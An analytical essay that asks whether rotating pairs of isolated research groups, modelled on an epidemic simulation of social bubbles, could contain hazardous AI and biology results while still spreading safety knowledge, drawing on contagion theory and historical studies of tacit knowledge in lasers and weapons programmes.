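# Sharing dangerous AI research in separate groups: does the epidemic model of social bubbles apply?

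## Why compare dangerous research to an epidemic?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes produces results that would help people do serious harm. Such a result may be a method, a dataset, a trained model, or just the finding that a system can do something its makers did not expect. Whoever makes the discovery has to decide whom to tell. Suppose a team finds that an AI tool for designing drugs can also design poisons that current safety checks miss. Publishing the finding would inform both the people who run the checks, who need to know quickly, and anyone hoping to get a poison past them. If the team tells no one, the checks will keep missing these poisons, and another group may make the same discovery next year.

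Debate over such cases usually weighs full publication against silence. Work on epidemics suggests also considering who meets whom. Cencetti, Lucchini and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal clustering of social interactions trades-off disease spreading and knowledge diffusion*, simulated a population divided into social *bubbles*, groups whose members meet each other often and outsiders rarely, and let the bubbles mix two at a time in rotation. This limited the spread of a disease while difficult knowledge kept spreading. Their concern was COVID-19 in workplaces and schools, but the drug-design team has much the same aim, to slow something harmful that spreads easily without slowing something useful that takes effort to learn. Could research groups that meet in rotating pairs contain a dangerous result while still teaching each other how to defend against it?

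### Hazardous results and dual use

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the source of the usual name for the general problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to include film spoilers. A *hazardous result* is a narrower term for a finding, dataset, method or model whose spread could help someone cause serious harm. A *holder* is a person who has such a result and could pass it on.

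Bostrom also distinguishes several forms of hazardous information. A data hazard consists of specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details from the general idea. A group that keeps its files secure can therefore still leak an idea hazard in conversation. Discussion can also create an attention hazard by singling out the most potent part of some material, even if that material is already public.

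Much hazardous research is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both protection and harm. Some of the best-known cases are in biology. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute that followed. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the report hinted at how to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox. Some experts replied that it helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues find no clear line between biological information that is useful only for harm and information that is safe to share. They add that the danger depends partly on who receives the information,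 since a rogue state may be able to use facts that are useless to a lone terrorist.

Dangerous findings are easier to handle in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the vendor, waits for a fix, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this tends to favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Such a flaw is a *patchable hazard*, one that a fix can make largely harmless.

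People in AI borrowed their arguments about disclosure from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that those arguments fit. Their main example dates from February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. But while a vendor can patch a program, no comparable fix protects readers from convincing fakes.

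These worries have since grown. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases of scientists using its chatbot Claude for work that might have contributed to biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The same month, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reported a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information an AI system uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a bioweapon. AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026).

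In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have found the result anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether a good defence exists that people can afford to install. Publication most helps attackers who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. The balance also depends on what researchers share, with whom, and when. Tiered access, which sorts material by danger and matches it to people according to their vetting, mainly controls who receives the research. Rotating pairs would add some control over when they receive it. Timing matters because nobody can take a disclosure back. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* says that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist" to release a technological hazard permanently.

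### One contact or several

Epidemiologists and sociologists picture a population as a *contact network*, with a point for each person and a link between any two people who meet. Links can change from day to day. Viruses, rumours and laboratory techniques all spread along them. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers in several disciplines use similar models for the spread of pathogens, knowledge and innovations. The models differ in their rules for how these pass from one person to another.

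In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish two such rules. In a *simple contagion*, one source is enough. A person can repeat a rumour or a football score after hearing it from one other person, and can catch a cold from a single carrier. The chance of transmission at any one meeting may be small, but repeated meetings make transmission more likely. If each meeting has a probability P of transmission, then the probability of transmission over E meetings is 1 − (1 − P)^E. If P is one in ten, transmission is slightly more likely than not after seven meetings with the same carrier.

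In a *complex contagion*, people adopt something only after encountering it in several others. A new technology that costs money and may not work can spread this way. Doctors in one study that Centola and Macy cite were reluctant to take up medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. *Complex contagions*, a later chapter by Centola, lists four sources of this reluctance: people may need others to coordinate with, fear disapproval, doubt that adoption is worthwhile, or need the excitement of a crowd. Safety researchers deciding whether to rebuild their tests around another group's method would plausibly have the first and third concerns.

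For Centola and Macy, a complex contagion spreads to a person only through contact with more than one person who has it, so repeated meetings with the same person are not enough. Cencetti and colleagues use the term more loosely, for anything that requires repeated contact. In their model, a person acquires a piece of knowledge after a set number of interactions with people who have it, and those interactions can all be with the same teacher.

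How a thing spreads determines which networks carry it well. One traveller between two villages can start an epidemic in the second, and one villager with a cousin in the city can bring home news of jobs. Such links between distant groups are *long ties*, and a simple contagion needs only a few of them. A complex contagion needs a *wide bridge*, which is several links between the same two groups, because a lone traveller convinces nobody. This is the reason to hope that bubbles would slow a disease more than a skill, since people inside a bubble get plenty of repetition but few links lead out of it. Letting two whole bubbles mix builds a temporary wide bridge between them.

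Later work has narrowed the contrast. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports that long ties speed up complex contagions too, once there is some noise in who adopts and when. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) reports that tightly clustered networks beat random ones by five percent or more only where reinforcement from others at least doubles the baseline chance of adopting, and studies of real social influence rarely find an effect that strong. If repeated contact helps researchers learn safety knowledge but isn't necessary, scattered links between groups might spread that knowledge as fast as bubbles would.

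### Carriers who recover and carriers who do not

A model must also specify how long a carrier keeps spreading the disease. In the *SIR model*, everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person becomes infected only by meeting an infected person, so the risk depends on the pattern of contacts. Infected people recover with time, whether or not they meet anyone, and then neither spread the disease nor catch it again. If a carrier has a one in ten chance of recovering each day, the average infection lasts ten days. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that an SIR outbreak always stops because eventually no infected people remain, though it may reach much of the population first.

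The *SI model* leaves out recovery, so anyone who becomes a carrier remains one. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, presents it as a model of rumours as well as infections. In *Model 13*, a teaching simulation of the process, the number of infected people rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off only when everyone is infected.

The difference shows in the ratio γ/β, where β is the rate at which a carrier would infect others if everybody were susceptible and γ is the rate of recovery. In a well-mixed population, an SIR outbreak grows only while the susceptible share is above this ratio. With β at 0.3 a day and γ at 0.1, the outbreak starts to shrink once fewer than a third of people are still susceptible. If γ is zero, the SIR model becomes the SI model, the ratio is also zero, and the infection grows for as long as there is anybody left to infect. Physicists therefore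 say that the SI model has no epidemic threshold (*Critical phenomena in complex networks*, 2007).

Cencetti and colleagues model the disease with a version of SIR and knowledge with SI, on the assumption that nobody forgets what they have learned. A hazardous result fits neither model neatly, because it does harm like a disease but is also knowledge. For such a result, *recovery* has to mean that it stops being dangerous, as a software flaw does once users have installed the patch, even if the people who know it still remember it.

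Epidemic models have been seriously tested at least once on the spread of a scientific technique. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) fitted several of them to the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations, in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. They went through each country's main physics journal page by page and counted the authors who used the diagrams. They also had historical records of who had learned from whom. In the early years the technique passed almost entirely through personal contact, from informal teacher to student or among peers. The plain SIR model missed the American counts by an average of 2.8 authors per data point, compared with 1.5 for a version that added a period of apprenticeship and a class of sceptics. Extra parameters improve almost any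 fit, and for the Soviet data the gain was tiny. But the historical record supports the idea that a difficult method spreads from person to person and takes time to learn.

A model that borrows the mathematics of epidemics may not lead to the same conclusions. In *Epidemics and Rumours*, a short note from the 1960s, Daley and Kendall warned that even the broad behaviour of a rumour model may differ from what the analogy with disease suggests. In a rumour model of that period, people stop spreading the story when they meet others who already know it, whereas carriers of a disease recover regardless of whom they meet.

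### The transfer argument

*Pairing* means letting two bubbles mix for a fixed period, called a *round*, before each moves on to another partner. *Safety research* means work intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI or its misuse, including defensive work in biology and computer security. The argument for applying the bubble arrangement to AI research has four premises.

1. Hazardous results spread by contact between people.
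2. Safety knowledge needs repeated contact to spread.
3. A hazardous result expires, or somebody catches it, before the groups change partners.
4. Someone can set and enforce who meets whom.

If all four hold, rotating pairs of research groups would contain the hazardous result and spread the safety knowledge.

Cencetti and colleagues offer their arrangement as an alternative to preventive quarantine during an epidemic. Their paper does not discuss hazardous research, so this argument is a reconstruction and not their own.

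Under premise 1, the hazard spreads through contact between groups, so scheduling their meetings can limit it. This doesn't cover a result that a holder posts online or that an attacker works out alone, because neither crosses a link between two groups. Premise 2 is why groups need to spend a whole round together. If people picked up safety knowledge at first hearing, a few stray contacts would spread it everywhere. Premise 3 plays the role of recovery in the SIR model, since a group whose hazard is still active at the end of a round carries it to the next partner. Premise 4 holds in a simulation, where the programmer sets every link, but real researchers also form links outside any schedule when they change jobs, marry each other or go to conferences.

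The four premises also adopt, without stating it, the original model's assumption that the disease and the knowledge are separate, and that what people know has no effect on who falls ill. The danger and the knowledge were not separate in the mousepox paper, because the finding that alerted defenders might also have helped an attacker. For the arrangement to work in AI research, people would have to be able to teach a defence for a whole round without revealing the result it defends against.

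## What did the model of bubbles and pairing find?

Cencetti and colleagues simulated 680 people in ten bubbles of 68, which they compare to teams or departments in an organisation. Their program generates a series of contact networks, called *layers*, each showing who is in contact with whom at one time. A layer has about 400 links, so the average person has slightly more than one. They chose these numbers to resemble those in the Copenhagen Network Study, a dataset of physical proximity between real people. A disease and twenty pieces of knowledge then spread over the same links.

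The total number of links stays near 400 in every arrangement tested. Block and colleagues' earlier proposal for social bubbles (2020) instead cut the links between groups. Any disease spreads more slowly when people meet less, so a simulation that cuts links can't separate the effect of the bubbles from the effect of less contact. In the newer model, people begin with as many contacts as before, and only whom they meet changes.

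### How many links leave a bubble

*Modularity*, written p, is the number of times likelier a link is between two members of one bubble than between members of different bubbles. Call the first chance p_in and the second p_out, so that p = p_in / p_out. With N people in B bubbles of n members each, the expected number of links in a layer is

L = B × [ n(n − 1)/2 × p_in + n(N − n)/2 × p_out ]

The first term is the number of possible pairs inside a bubble. The second is the number of pairs with one member outside it, halved because each such pair involves two bubbles.

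Ten bubbles of 68 people contain 22,780 possible pairs inside bubbles and 208,080 that cross between them. Crossing pairs are about nine times as numerous, so p has to be well above 1 before most links fall inside bubbles. In their most divided network, Cencetti and colleagues set p to 199. The 400 links then split in the ratio 199 × 22,780 to 208,080, so about 382 fall inside bubbles and about 18, or 4.4%, cross. At p = 5, the setting they use for a population without bubbles, about 259 links cross, or 65%. They say that bubbles do not exist in practice at this setting, which is nearly right, but a faint group structure remains because complete mixing would make 90% of links cross.

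Higher modularity also makes people meet the same colleagues more often. Two given members of a bubble are linked in about one of every 60 layers at p = 199, compared with about one of every 161 at p = 5. This is a large difference for anything that takes several meetings to learn.

### A disease and twenty pieces of knowledge

The disease starts with one infected person and follows a version of the SIR model that Cencetti and colleagues adapted from work on COVID-19. A carrier's infectiousness depends on the time since infection and peaks at around five days. Every infection ends after exactly ten days and leaves the person immune. In the textbook SIR model some carriers recover on the first day and others take weeks, but here anyone scheduling meetings knows the longest time a carrier can stay infectious. With these settings, one carrier infects an average of 1.64 people while everybody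 else is still susceptible (the basic reproduction number, R0).

Four in five carriers develop symptoms, and in the main simulations a carrier with symptoms has a 0.1 chance of going into isolation. Isolation cuts all of a person's links for ten days, so they can't infect, teach or learn from anyone. The disease affects the spread of knowledge only through isolation and, in one scenario, preventive quarantine.

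Each of the twenty pieces of knowledge starts with one randomly chosen person. Anyone else acquires a piece after K interactions with people who already have it, and the count never resets. On average, each bubble starts with two of the twenty pieces among its members.

Neither the published article nor the earlier preprint gives a value for K, although the speed of learning depends on it. The numbers of days in the results are therefore useful only for comparing scenarios. The day by which a piece of knowledge reaches most of a bubble can't be used to estimate how long a research group would need to learn a real technique, because a larger K would make that day later.

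### Four scenarios

Cencetti and colleagues compare four arrangements and average 200 simulations of each. All four include isolating carriers with symptoms, so even the first gives the population some protection.

| Scenario | Modularity | Highest share of people infected at once | Spread of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 5 | Almost a third | Close to zero until the epidemic is over |
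| Isolation and quarantine | 5 | 12% | Starts even later |
| Isolation and bubbles | 199 | Between the two above | Starts early inside bubbles, with part of it in place by day 43; slow to reach everyone |
| Isolation, bubbles and pairing | 199 | 11% | Rises in steps from the start |

In the quarantine scenario, each carrier's isolation triggers tracing of their contacts from the past seven days. Each contact, infected or not, has a one in ten chance of being quarantined for up to ten days. This flattened the epidemic, but 34% of the population spent time in quarantine while healthy. The epidemic also lasted longer, and because knowledge did not spread until few people were infected or confined, learning took longer than with isolation alone.

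With bubbles but no quarantine, more people were infected at once than under quarantine, though fewer than with isolation alone. Learning began during the epidemic, because people kept meeting the same colleagues and soon learned what anyone in their bubble knew. Progress was slow after that, because only about 18 links in each layer crossed between bubbles. These links were scattered across the whole population, so a person took a long time to collect K exposures to something known only in another bubble.

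With pairing, people stayed in their bubbles, but all of a bubble's links to other bubbles went to a single partner bubble, which changed every ten days. A bubble therefore took nine rounds, or 90 days, to meet the other nine. Average knowledge rose quickly after each change of partner, then levelled off once most people had learned what the new partner could teach them. The epidemic peaked at 11%, about the same as with quarantine.

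The 12% for quarantine is for one particular level of contact tracing. More thorough tracing lowered infections further, so the 11% for pairing does not show that pairing contains a disease better than quarantine does. Cencetti and colleagues describe quarantine as the most effective strategy for reducing infections. Their case for pairing is that it achieved a similar peak without confining healthy people, and that people could learn from other groups in the meantime.

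Cencetti and colleagues compare their settings by the peak number of simultaneous infections and by the speed of learning, not by the total number of people infected. They want a low peak so that hospitals do not run out of intensive-care beds, and a hospital copes better with 200 patients spread over a year than with 200 in one week. Spreading out the arrival of 200 new holders of a dangerous method has no equivalent benefit, since any of them might misuse it or pass it on. The total number of people who ever learn the method is therefore a more useful measure for dangerous research, and an arrangement can lower the peak a good deal while changing this total only slightly.

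Averaging over 200 simulations raises a similar difficulty. The average is useful to a health service planning for many local outbreaks, but a laboratory with a single dangerous result gets only one outcome, so it would want to know how bad the worst few simulations were.

### Why concentrating the links helps

Ten bubbles form 45 possible pairs. Without pairing, the 18 crossing links in each layer are shared among all 45, or about 0.4 links per pair. During a round of pairing, only five pairs are open. If the total number of crossing links is unchanged, each open pair gets about 3.5 links, nine times as many. Each bubble still has the same number of outside links, but they all lead to one other bubble.

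Most of those extra links add little to the spread of the disease. One contact can be enough to start an outbreak in a new bubble, so an infected bubble with links to nine others could start outbreaks in all nine. If all its links go to a single partner, the disease can enter only one new bubble in that round, and later contacts are often with people who already have it.

The same redundancy helps knowledge spread. During a round, a member of one bubble contacts someone in the partner bubble about once in every 19 layers. Any given pair is linked only about once in 1,300 layers, so these exposures nearly always come from different members of the partner bubble. If everyone in the partner bubble already knows a method, the links between bubbles only have to start it spreading in the other bubble, because the first few members there to collect K exposures can teach it to their own colleagues,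 whom they meet much more often.

A bubble can also pass on what it learned from earlier partners. A bubble that starts with two pieces of knowledge could have four after the first round, up to eight after the second and up to sixteen after the third, if each round is long enough for complete teaching and each new partner brings only new material. Much of the knowledge could therefore reach a bubble well before it has met all the others. The disease would spread through the population in the same way if carriers did not recover.

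Pairing bubbles slows the disease, though some infections still spread to the next partner. Infections and rounds both last ten days in the main simulation, so anybody infected before a round began has recovered by the end of it. But a person who catches the disease on day six of a round is infected until day sixteen and is most infectious around day eleven, just after the bubbles have changed partners. Cencetti and colleagues say only that a fraction of carriers recover before the change.

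In the paired scenario, every link between bubbles goes to the scheduled partner. The 11% peak therefore depends on perfect compliance, so it is a best case for any organisation that tried to copy the arrangement.

### Choosing the modularity and the length of a round

The model has two main settings, and the first is modularity (p). Raising p lowered the peak of infections in every version that Cencetti and colleagues tried, because an outbreak tends to stay within a few bubbles. The effect was considerable, though smaller than that of more thorough quarantine.

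Knowledge spread fastest at a middle value of p. If p is very low, people rarely meet the same colleagues twice, and the population behaves as if it had no bubbles. If p is very high, the members of each bubble quickly learn what the others in it know, then have almost no contact with anyone who could teach them more. A population with weak groups could therefore improve both containment and learning by strengthening them, but raising p beyond the best value for learning improves containment while slowing the spread of knowledge.

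The second setting is the length of a round, which was five, ten or twenty days. Twenty-day rounds gave the fewest infections because more carriers recovered or went into isolation before their bubble met a new one. Shorter rounds were better for spreading all the knowledge to everyone. Meeting all nine other bubbles takes 45 days with five-day rounds and 180 days with twenty-day rounds, and a bubble that still lacks one piece of knowledge may have to wait until it is paired with one that has it.

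The length of the round hardly affected the time to reach the earlier milestones, such as half of all the knowledge. If this holds more widely, research groups that need a shared core of safety methods, but not all of each other's expertise, might use long rounds with very little delay. Long rounds would cause much longer delays for groups that depend on one rare skill.

It is less clear how far these findings extend beyond the main simulation. In the supplement to the preprint, Cencetti and colleagues repeat the analysis with five bubbles of 136 people and twenty bubbles of 34, and with populations of 510 and 850. The results were similar, and they conclude that the number and size of the bubbles matter less than p. But the same p can produce different amounts of contact between bubbles. By the link equation, at p = 199, about 2% of links cross between bubbles with five bubbles and about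 9% with twenty. An organisation copying the arrangement would do better to decide how many meetings may cross group boundaries, and work out p from that.

The number of groups also determines how long a tour takes. Twenty bubbles need nineteen rounds, or 190 days if each round lasts ten days. With five bubbles, one sits out each round because an odd number can't be split into pairs.

Changes to the disease mattered more. In the preprint, infections lasted 25 days instead of ten, and the peaks with isolation alone and with quarantine were much higher than in the published version. Longer rounds also appeared to speed up the first stages of learning in the preprint, but this effect is not visible in the published results. The general pattern was the same in both versions, but the advice on how long a round should be changed somewhat. A group that took its schedule from the published results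 would be relying on the assumption of a ten-day infection as much as on the idea of pairing.

Cencetti and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They explored only some of the possible settings for the disease and the knowledge, and they expect the best value of p to change with those settings. They did not vary the density of contacts. Their networks are synthetic, with contacts that are random apart from the division into bubbles. They chose this design so that any effect they found would come from the bubbles and not from another feature of the network.

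In real research communities, some people know everybody and others speak mainly to one collaborator. A well-connected person who belongs informally to three groups could undo much of the separation, and the simulation includes no such person. The paper is good evidence that pairing can separate the spread of a disease from the spread of knowledge under stated conditions, but it does not show how often real groups meet those conditions.

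### Does difficult knowledge need bubbles?

Cencetti and colleagues consider the finding that communities help complex knowledge spread one of their most important results. They cite an earlier study that also found a best intermediate level of modularity. In it, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2014) used a *linear threshold model*, in which people adopt an idea once a large enough share of their neighbours has done so. The links in that model never change. Strong communities helped an idea spread locally, weak ones helped it spread across the whole network, and an intermediate strength produced the widest and fastest cascades. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up. Since these models differ in their rules and networks, the existence of a middle optimum looks fairly solid, even if nobody can say in advance where it lies for a particular community.

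What is in dispute is how much repeated contact people actually need. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, by Allison Wan, Christoph Riedl and David Lazer, examines this with a more flexible rule for adoption. At every exposure a person adopts with probability p(c), where c is the number of different neighbours with the behaviour whom that person has met so far:

- p(c) = 0 if c = 0
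- p(c) = p₁ if c is at least 1 but below i
- p(c) = p₂ if c is i or more

A person who meets an adopter adopts with probability p₁. Once they meet their i-th different adopter, the probability becomes p₂ for that meeting and later ones, because the adopters' examples reinforce each other. Neither probability depends on modularity. Suppose that i is 2, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.8. A person who meets three different adopters has a 0.2 chance of adopting at the first meeting and a 0.8 chance at each of the next two, so the overall probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 97%. A person who meets the same adopter three times has a 0.2 chance each time, so the overall probability is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

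Wan and colleagues ran this rule on two types of network, clustered and random, in which everybody has the same number of neighbours. In the clustered network, people form a ring and are linked to those nearest them, so neighbours tend to know each other. The random network has the same number of links, but with their ends shuffled. Clustered links provide reinforcement because several of a person's neighbours are likely to adopt together, but random links provide more reach because fewer of them lead to people who have already heard.

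The simulations covered all combinations in which p₂ is at least as large as p₁, with 100 runs of each on both the clustered and the random network. The clustered network reached at least 5% more of the population than the random one in at most 22% of the combinations. This maximum occurred when each person had ten neighbours, the threshold was two and adopters influenced others for only one time step. In most other cases the random network did as well or better, and where both networks reached nearly everyone, the random one was faster.

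The 22% is a share of the mathematically possible combinations, not of real skills or habits. Wan and colleagues suspect that only a small share of real ones spread better in tight groups. Unlike the links in their rings, the links in the bubbles of Cencetti and colleagues change from one layer to the next. Clustering did somewhat better than on rings when the network was a two-dimensional grid, where a spreading behaviour can go around people who fail to adopt it.

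How long adopters remain influential turned out to matter a great deal. On a random network, something keeps spreading if each adopter convinces on average at least one of their remaining neighbours. With k neighbours per person and T time steps of influence, this requires p₁ to be at least

1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

If people have ten neighbours and influence them for one time step, the required chance is about 11% per exposure. It falls to about 2.3% with five time steps and approaches zero with unlimited influence. The longer people influence others, the less the spread depends on reinforcement from several neighbours.

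Knowledge in the bubble model has unlimited influence, because nobody forgets it or stops teaching it. In the simulations by Wan and colleagues, clustered networks keep an advantage under these conditions only if p₁ is almost exactly zero. With nearly any chance of adopting from a single neighbour, both kinds of network reach everyone and the random one gets there sooner. Under the rule that Cencetti and colleagues use, a person cannot acquire the knowledge before the Kth exposure and is certain to acquire it then. This is close to the combination most favourable to clustering, with p₁ at 0 and p₂ at 1. Their finding that communities help knowledge spread may depend heavily on that choice.

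*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, by Dean Eckles and colleagues, raises a similar doubt in a different way. They first model people in a ring, each linked to the four nearest, and a behaviour that a person normally adopts only after two neighbours have. On this ring the behaviour spreads steadily from one end of the adopting group to the next person along, taking about n/2 time steps to reach n people. They then replace half the links with random ones and allow a small probability, q, that one adopting neighbour is enough.

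At first the behaviour still spreads slowly around the ring. Once the group of adopters is large enough, two of its random links happen to end at the same distant person, forming a wide bridge. A second group of adopters starts there, and later a third somewhere else. In simulations with 1,000 people, the behaviour spread faster on the rewired network than on the clustered one whenever a single contact had more than a 0.74% chance of success (q > 0.0074).

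Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread over the recorded social networks of villages in China, India and Uganda and over Facebook friendships at American colleges. A person linked to two adopters always adopted, and a person linked to one adopted with probability 0.05. Rewiring a tenth of the links at random shortened the average time to reach 90% of the population in every set of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more links at random shortened that time more than adding 25% more links between people who already had friends in common.

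One mathematical result gives bubbles some support. When single-contact adoption can happen only between close neighbours on the ring, replacing a few local links with long ones slows the spread. The missing links interrupt local progress, and the new ones are too few to reach the same distant person. The number of rewired links has to exceed roughly the square root of the population before the long links speed up the spread. For research groups, this suggests that replacing a few internal meetings with isolated outside contacts could slow the spread within groups without helping it between them, and that contact between groups works better when there is a lot of it. Pairing provides that much contact while a round lasts.

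Part of the disagreement comes from what each model counts. Cencetti and colleagues count exposures, so K conversations with one teacher are enough. Wan and colleagues count distinct neighbours, and Eckles and colleagues require two of them to guarantee adoption. Learning to use difficult software probably resembles the first rule, since one good colleague can teach it in enough sessions. Deciding whether to replace a laboratory's safety tests with another group's may resemble the second, because a sceptical researcher will want to see that several others have made the change without regretting it.

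If the first rule is right, bubbles are only one way to get repeated contact. They help in the simulation because links change all the time, so a person in a mixed population seldom meets the same teacher again. Two researchers in different groups who spoke every week would also reach K, without their groups mixing. This standing link would pass on knowledge that takes repeated contact, but a hazardous result could also spread through it in every round, which a rotating schedule is meant to prevent.

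If safety knowledge sometimes passes in a single conversation, containment is the only argument for bubbles, because keeping groups apart would delay the knowledge along with the hazard. Pairing might still be worth the delay if the hazardous result were dangerous enough and expired soon enough. But communities help safety researchers learn only when people almost never acquire the knowledge from one contact and cannot simply arrange to see the same teacher again.

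## Does dangerous knowledge pass on a single contact?

Whether one contact is enough depends on what is being shared. A person can pass on a list of poisons, a piece of code or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) by sending a file. The recipient then has a complete copy and can send it on the same day. Knowledge of a software flaw spreads almost as easily, since a few sentences may show a competent programmer where the flaw is. Hazards like these spread as simple contagions, and far more readily than a cold does.

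Nobody learns from one conversation how to keep cells alive in a dish or judge whether a small change will ruin a complicated design. Such skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who study the sociology of technology: tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Keeping groups apart will considerably slow the spread of a skill that cannot be written down, but if it just hasn't been written down yet, one careful note could make it possible to share as a file.

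The bubble model needs hazards to pass in a single contact, as a file can, and safety knowledge to take repeated contact, as a technique does. But premise 1, that hazards spread by contact between people, suits skills better than files, because anyone who has a file can post it online. Skills take repeated contact to learn, just as safety knowledge does under premise 2. A meeting schedule therefore controls dangerous skills better than dangerous files, but long meetings also help to teach those skills.

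### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

The classic evidence on tacit knowledge in science concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it classified until 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, toured them and interviewed their members at length. He later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. Because a laser either works or does not, he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge.

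Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from another that had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. One visit was often not enough, and the visitors had to go back with more questions. A British group outside the sample built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. But anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

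The experts often could not have said what the newcomers were missing. Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold a large capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show that the length of the connecting lead mattered. Someone with only the diagram would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the lead would then be too long for the laser to work.

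Once somebody has noticed the problem, though, they can simply tell others to "keep the lead short." Other details were missing because people withheld them. Competing laboratories showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered questions without volunteering anything, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published articles never contain enough for others to repeat the work. This kind of secrecy fails as soon as one person talks. The study is therefore good evidence that the papers of the time did not convey the skill, but weaker evidence that no paper could have. Collins does mention one unusually detailed article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors.

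News that the laser worked spread differently, since most of the British scientists first read it in a short note in *New Scientist*. For a difficult result, the news that something is possible can therefore spread at a different speed from the ability to do it. The news alone can help an attacker, because people persist longer when they know that success is possible. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, describes how Western physicists disbelieved certain Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire until, after the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting scientist reproduced them in a British laboratory. The trick was to grease a thread with oil from human skin. His hosts still needed about a year to match his results, even though they knew the trick and had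 seen it work.

### Copying the bomb

Weapons programmes are a harder test because their members had the strongest reasons to learn fast. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount that in June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it. They included some of the best physicists in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb and took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original.

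Missing skill doesn't explain the whole delay, because the Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years whatever its designers knew. Mackenzie and Spinardi's interviews with designers at the two main American weapons laboratories are more direct evidence that skill matters. By then those laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but the designers were emphatic that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, turning an excellent astrophysicist into one takes about ten years.

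Dennis also describes a case in which secrecy was no obstacle. In 1952 the United States decided to set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything the first, Los Alamos, had written down. Livermore's first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. But Livermore was trying out unfamiliar designs and materials rather than simply repeating what Los Alamos had done.

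Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and lengthen the work. Mackenzie and Spinardi allow that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Producing a design on paper is easier still. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes an experiment in which an American weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing of the subject and asked them to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified material alone. They succeeded, but never had to build the weapon. The nuclear record suggests that the difficulty of a dangerous skill delays its spread by years but does not prevent it permanently.

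### What compartments did to weapons programmes

Covert weapons programmes have long divided their staff into compartments, somewhat like bubbles, so that no single defector or spy can reveal the whole programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that this secrecy also restricts the spread of knowledge inside the programme, in small terrorist groups as well as in states. She told Hear This Idea that a scientist stuck at one stage may not know that a colleague elsewhere could solve the problem, or even that the colleague exists. Managers of covert programmes also tend to appoint people for loyalty rather than for the competence the work requires.

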